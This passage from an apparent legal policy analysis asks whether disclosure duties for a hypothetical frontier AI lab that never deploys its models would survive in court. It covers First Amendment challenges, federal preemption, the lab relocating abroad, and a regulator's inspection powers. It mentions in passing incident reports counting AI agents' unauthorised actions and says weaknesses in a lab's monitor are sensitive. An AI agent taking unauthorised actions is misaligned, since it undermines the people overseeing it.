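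Even if California wins, the reasoning may not help defend duties imposed on the example lab. AB 2013 covers only systems available to the public in California, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains, and the trial court relied on the needs of people choosing between models. Because nobody can choose the example lab's model, the lab could argue that its public filing is not commercial speech at all. It could also argue that experts disagree about catastrophic risk, so the law forces it to take a position in a scientific and political dispute, as the social media law did.

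The government's best answer is that most of the public filing contains no opinion. The lab would state how many frontier models it holds, how many unauthorised actions its agents took and when a test result crossed a threshold the lab had set itself. Factories must publicly report their toxic emissions for the benefit of neighbours who may never buy anything from them. Preventing attacks and mass casualties is also about as strong an interest as a government can claim.

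Another recent ruling offers some support for separating facts from judgements. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A count of AI incidents resembles a report of direct emissions, while a written assessment of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to a climate-risk report. The comparison is loose because AI incidents are harder to define than tonnes of carbon dioxide.

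The same limit applies to securities law. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of the conflict minerals rule because it made companies describe their own products as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court left most of the reporting duty in place.

A requirement to report confidentially to a regulator is probably easier to defend than a public filing requirement, because the lab does not have to tell the public anything, but a court could still strike it down. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting charities' donor lists, even though the state had promised to keep them private. That decision rested on donors' freedom of association, which reporting a training compute figure hardly threatens. The confidential option also makes public filing harder to defend, since under strict scrutiny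 a lab could argue that confidential reporting is a less intrusive way to protect safety.

The example lab's filing would be easiest to defend if the law put facts in the public version and explanations in the confidential one. The law should also state that if a court strikes down one duty, the others remain in force.

### Federal preemption

Congress could also override, or preempt, a state law, because under the Constitution a valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state frontier AI rules.

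The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge these laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objects that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

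Butler is right that the order by itself preempts nothing, but pressure can weaken or stop state laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. A frontier AI bill from Republican legislator Doug Fiefia failed in the Utah Senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

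The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have gone much further. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). States could still have enforced general laws and rules on how people use models after deployment. The rules on use would have had little to cover at a lab that never deploys anything, because almost everything it does could count as development. Bullock thought courts would probably read the development phrase as covering more than the three state frontier laws. The sponsors listed California's training-data law among those the draft would override, in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

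The FRONTIER Act would restrict states on a narrower subject, but with no time limit. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" could cause years of litigation. California might argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they predate the bill, while a lab would reply that the clause also stops states from enforcing existing laws.

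This clause would do the most harm when combined with the bill's revenue condition. The example lab would have to give the federal government little beyond incident reports, and states could not use a spending test to cover it. A state could probably still require an audited statement of the lab's funding and owners, since that is not information about catastrophic risk.

Bullock makes the strongest case for a federal system, arguing that the federal government has far more money and technical expertise than any state, handles national security, and needs years to build a capable regulator before a crisis. Bullock would accept preemption that replaced state transparency, audit and incident rules with equivalent federal ones, but considered the broader preemption in the June draft harmful overall. The main counterargument is that a federal standard should be a minimum that states can add to.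 The example lab illustrates why, because if states could not add requirements, a gap in the federal definition would apply in every state.

Representative Trahan has moved towards that position. In a summary published on 19 November 2026, she called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. The current bill will expire with this Congress in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. They would also have to decide who judges which law is more protective. A state law might cover more labs but allow more time to report incidents, in which case comparing the laws as a whole could give a different result from comparing them duty by duty.

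### Moving away

The lab could also leave the jurisdiction. SSI has had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv since it launched, and its 50 employees could relocate more easily than a car factory could.

Individual states are the most exposed to this kind of avoidance. The example lab could escape New York's RAISE Act by keeping its staff and computers out of the state. A state can normally respond by regulating what a company sells there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, wherever the pigs were raised. But the example lab sells nothing, so a state it had left would have little to regulate.

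A federal law would be much harder to escape. The FRONTIER Act would cover any entity that trains a frontier model and operates in interstate or foreign commerce, so it would presumably still cover a lab with researchers in Tel Aviv and rented chips in Texas. If the lab also moved its chips and staff abroad, American officials could pressure its US investors and suppliers, but they could not easily inspect its servers or enforce a fine.

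The lab would probably lose less by complying with the law than by moving abroad. The audit described earlier would cost it about $1.8 million a year, while moving would cut its staff by a fifth if ten researchers refused to go. A lab that valued secrecy above everything might still leave. A drafter can limit the damage from such a move by covering any lab that is incorporated in the country or has research staff, computing or model weights there, and by requiring 30 days' notice before a lab moves a frontier model's weights abroad.

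### What the regulator needs

A regulator needs staff to use any of these powers. Bullock cites xAI's safety framework, which describes the company's practices only in general terms but still complies with SB 53 because California has no realistic way to demand more. New York's office can write additional rules, but the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to do so.

Federal funding is also uncertain. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* noted that Trump's order establishing the centre could not fund it without Congress. The FRONTIER Act has no general funding clause, only a fee on large developers to cover the cost of the register. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing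 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted one critic of the June draft as saying it would be "just words on paper" without federal workers.

A small specialist office would not be expensive. If it employed 40 people at a total cost of $300,000 each and divided the bill equally among 15 frontier developers, each developer would pay $800,000 a year, or 0.16% of the example lab's average AI spending. Hiring people who understand frontier models would be harder, because labs can offer them millions of dollars in shares.

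The office would also need to store what it collects securely. The FRONTIER Act would let only staff with a specific need see incident and internal-use reports, and New York's office has a similar duty. Neither text specifies a security standard. The most sensitive material, such as weaknesses in the lab's monitor, could stay at the lab, where officials could read it, and the regulator should never hold model weights.

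Finally, the regulator needs the power to inspect labs directly. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to the lab's staff and systems, but it would not let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security enter the lab, demand its logs or interview its engineers. The Act is also inconsistent about the audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary only the redacted version, while another requires the lab to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

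A power to inspect would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. A neutral inspection plan can justify that warrant without evidence of a crime, so the regulator could schedule visits to every frontier developer and get a warrant for any that refused entry. For a surprise visit, it could seek the warrant in advance without telling the lab.
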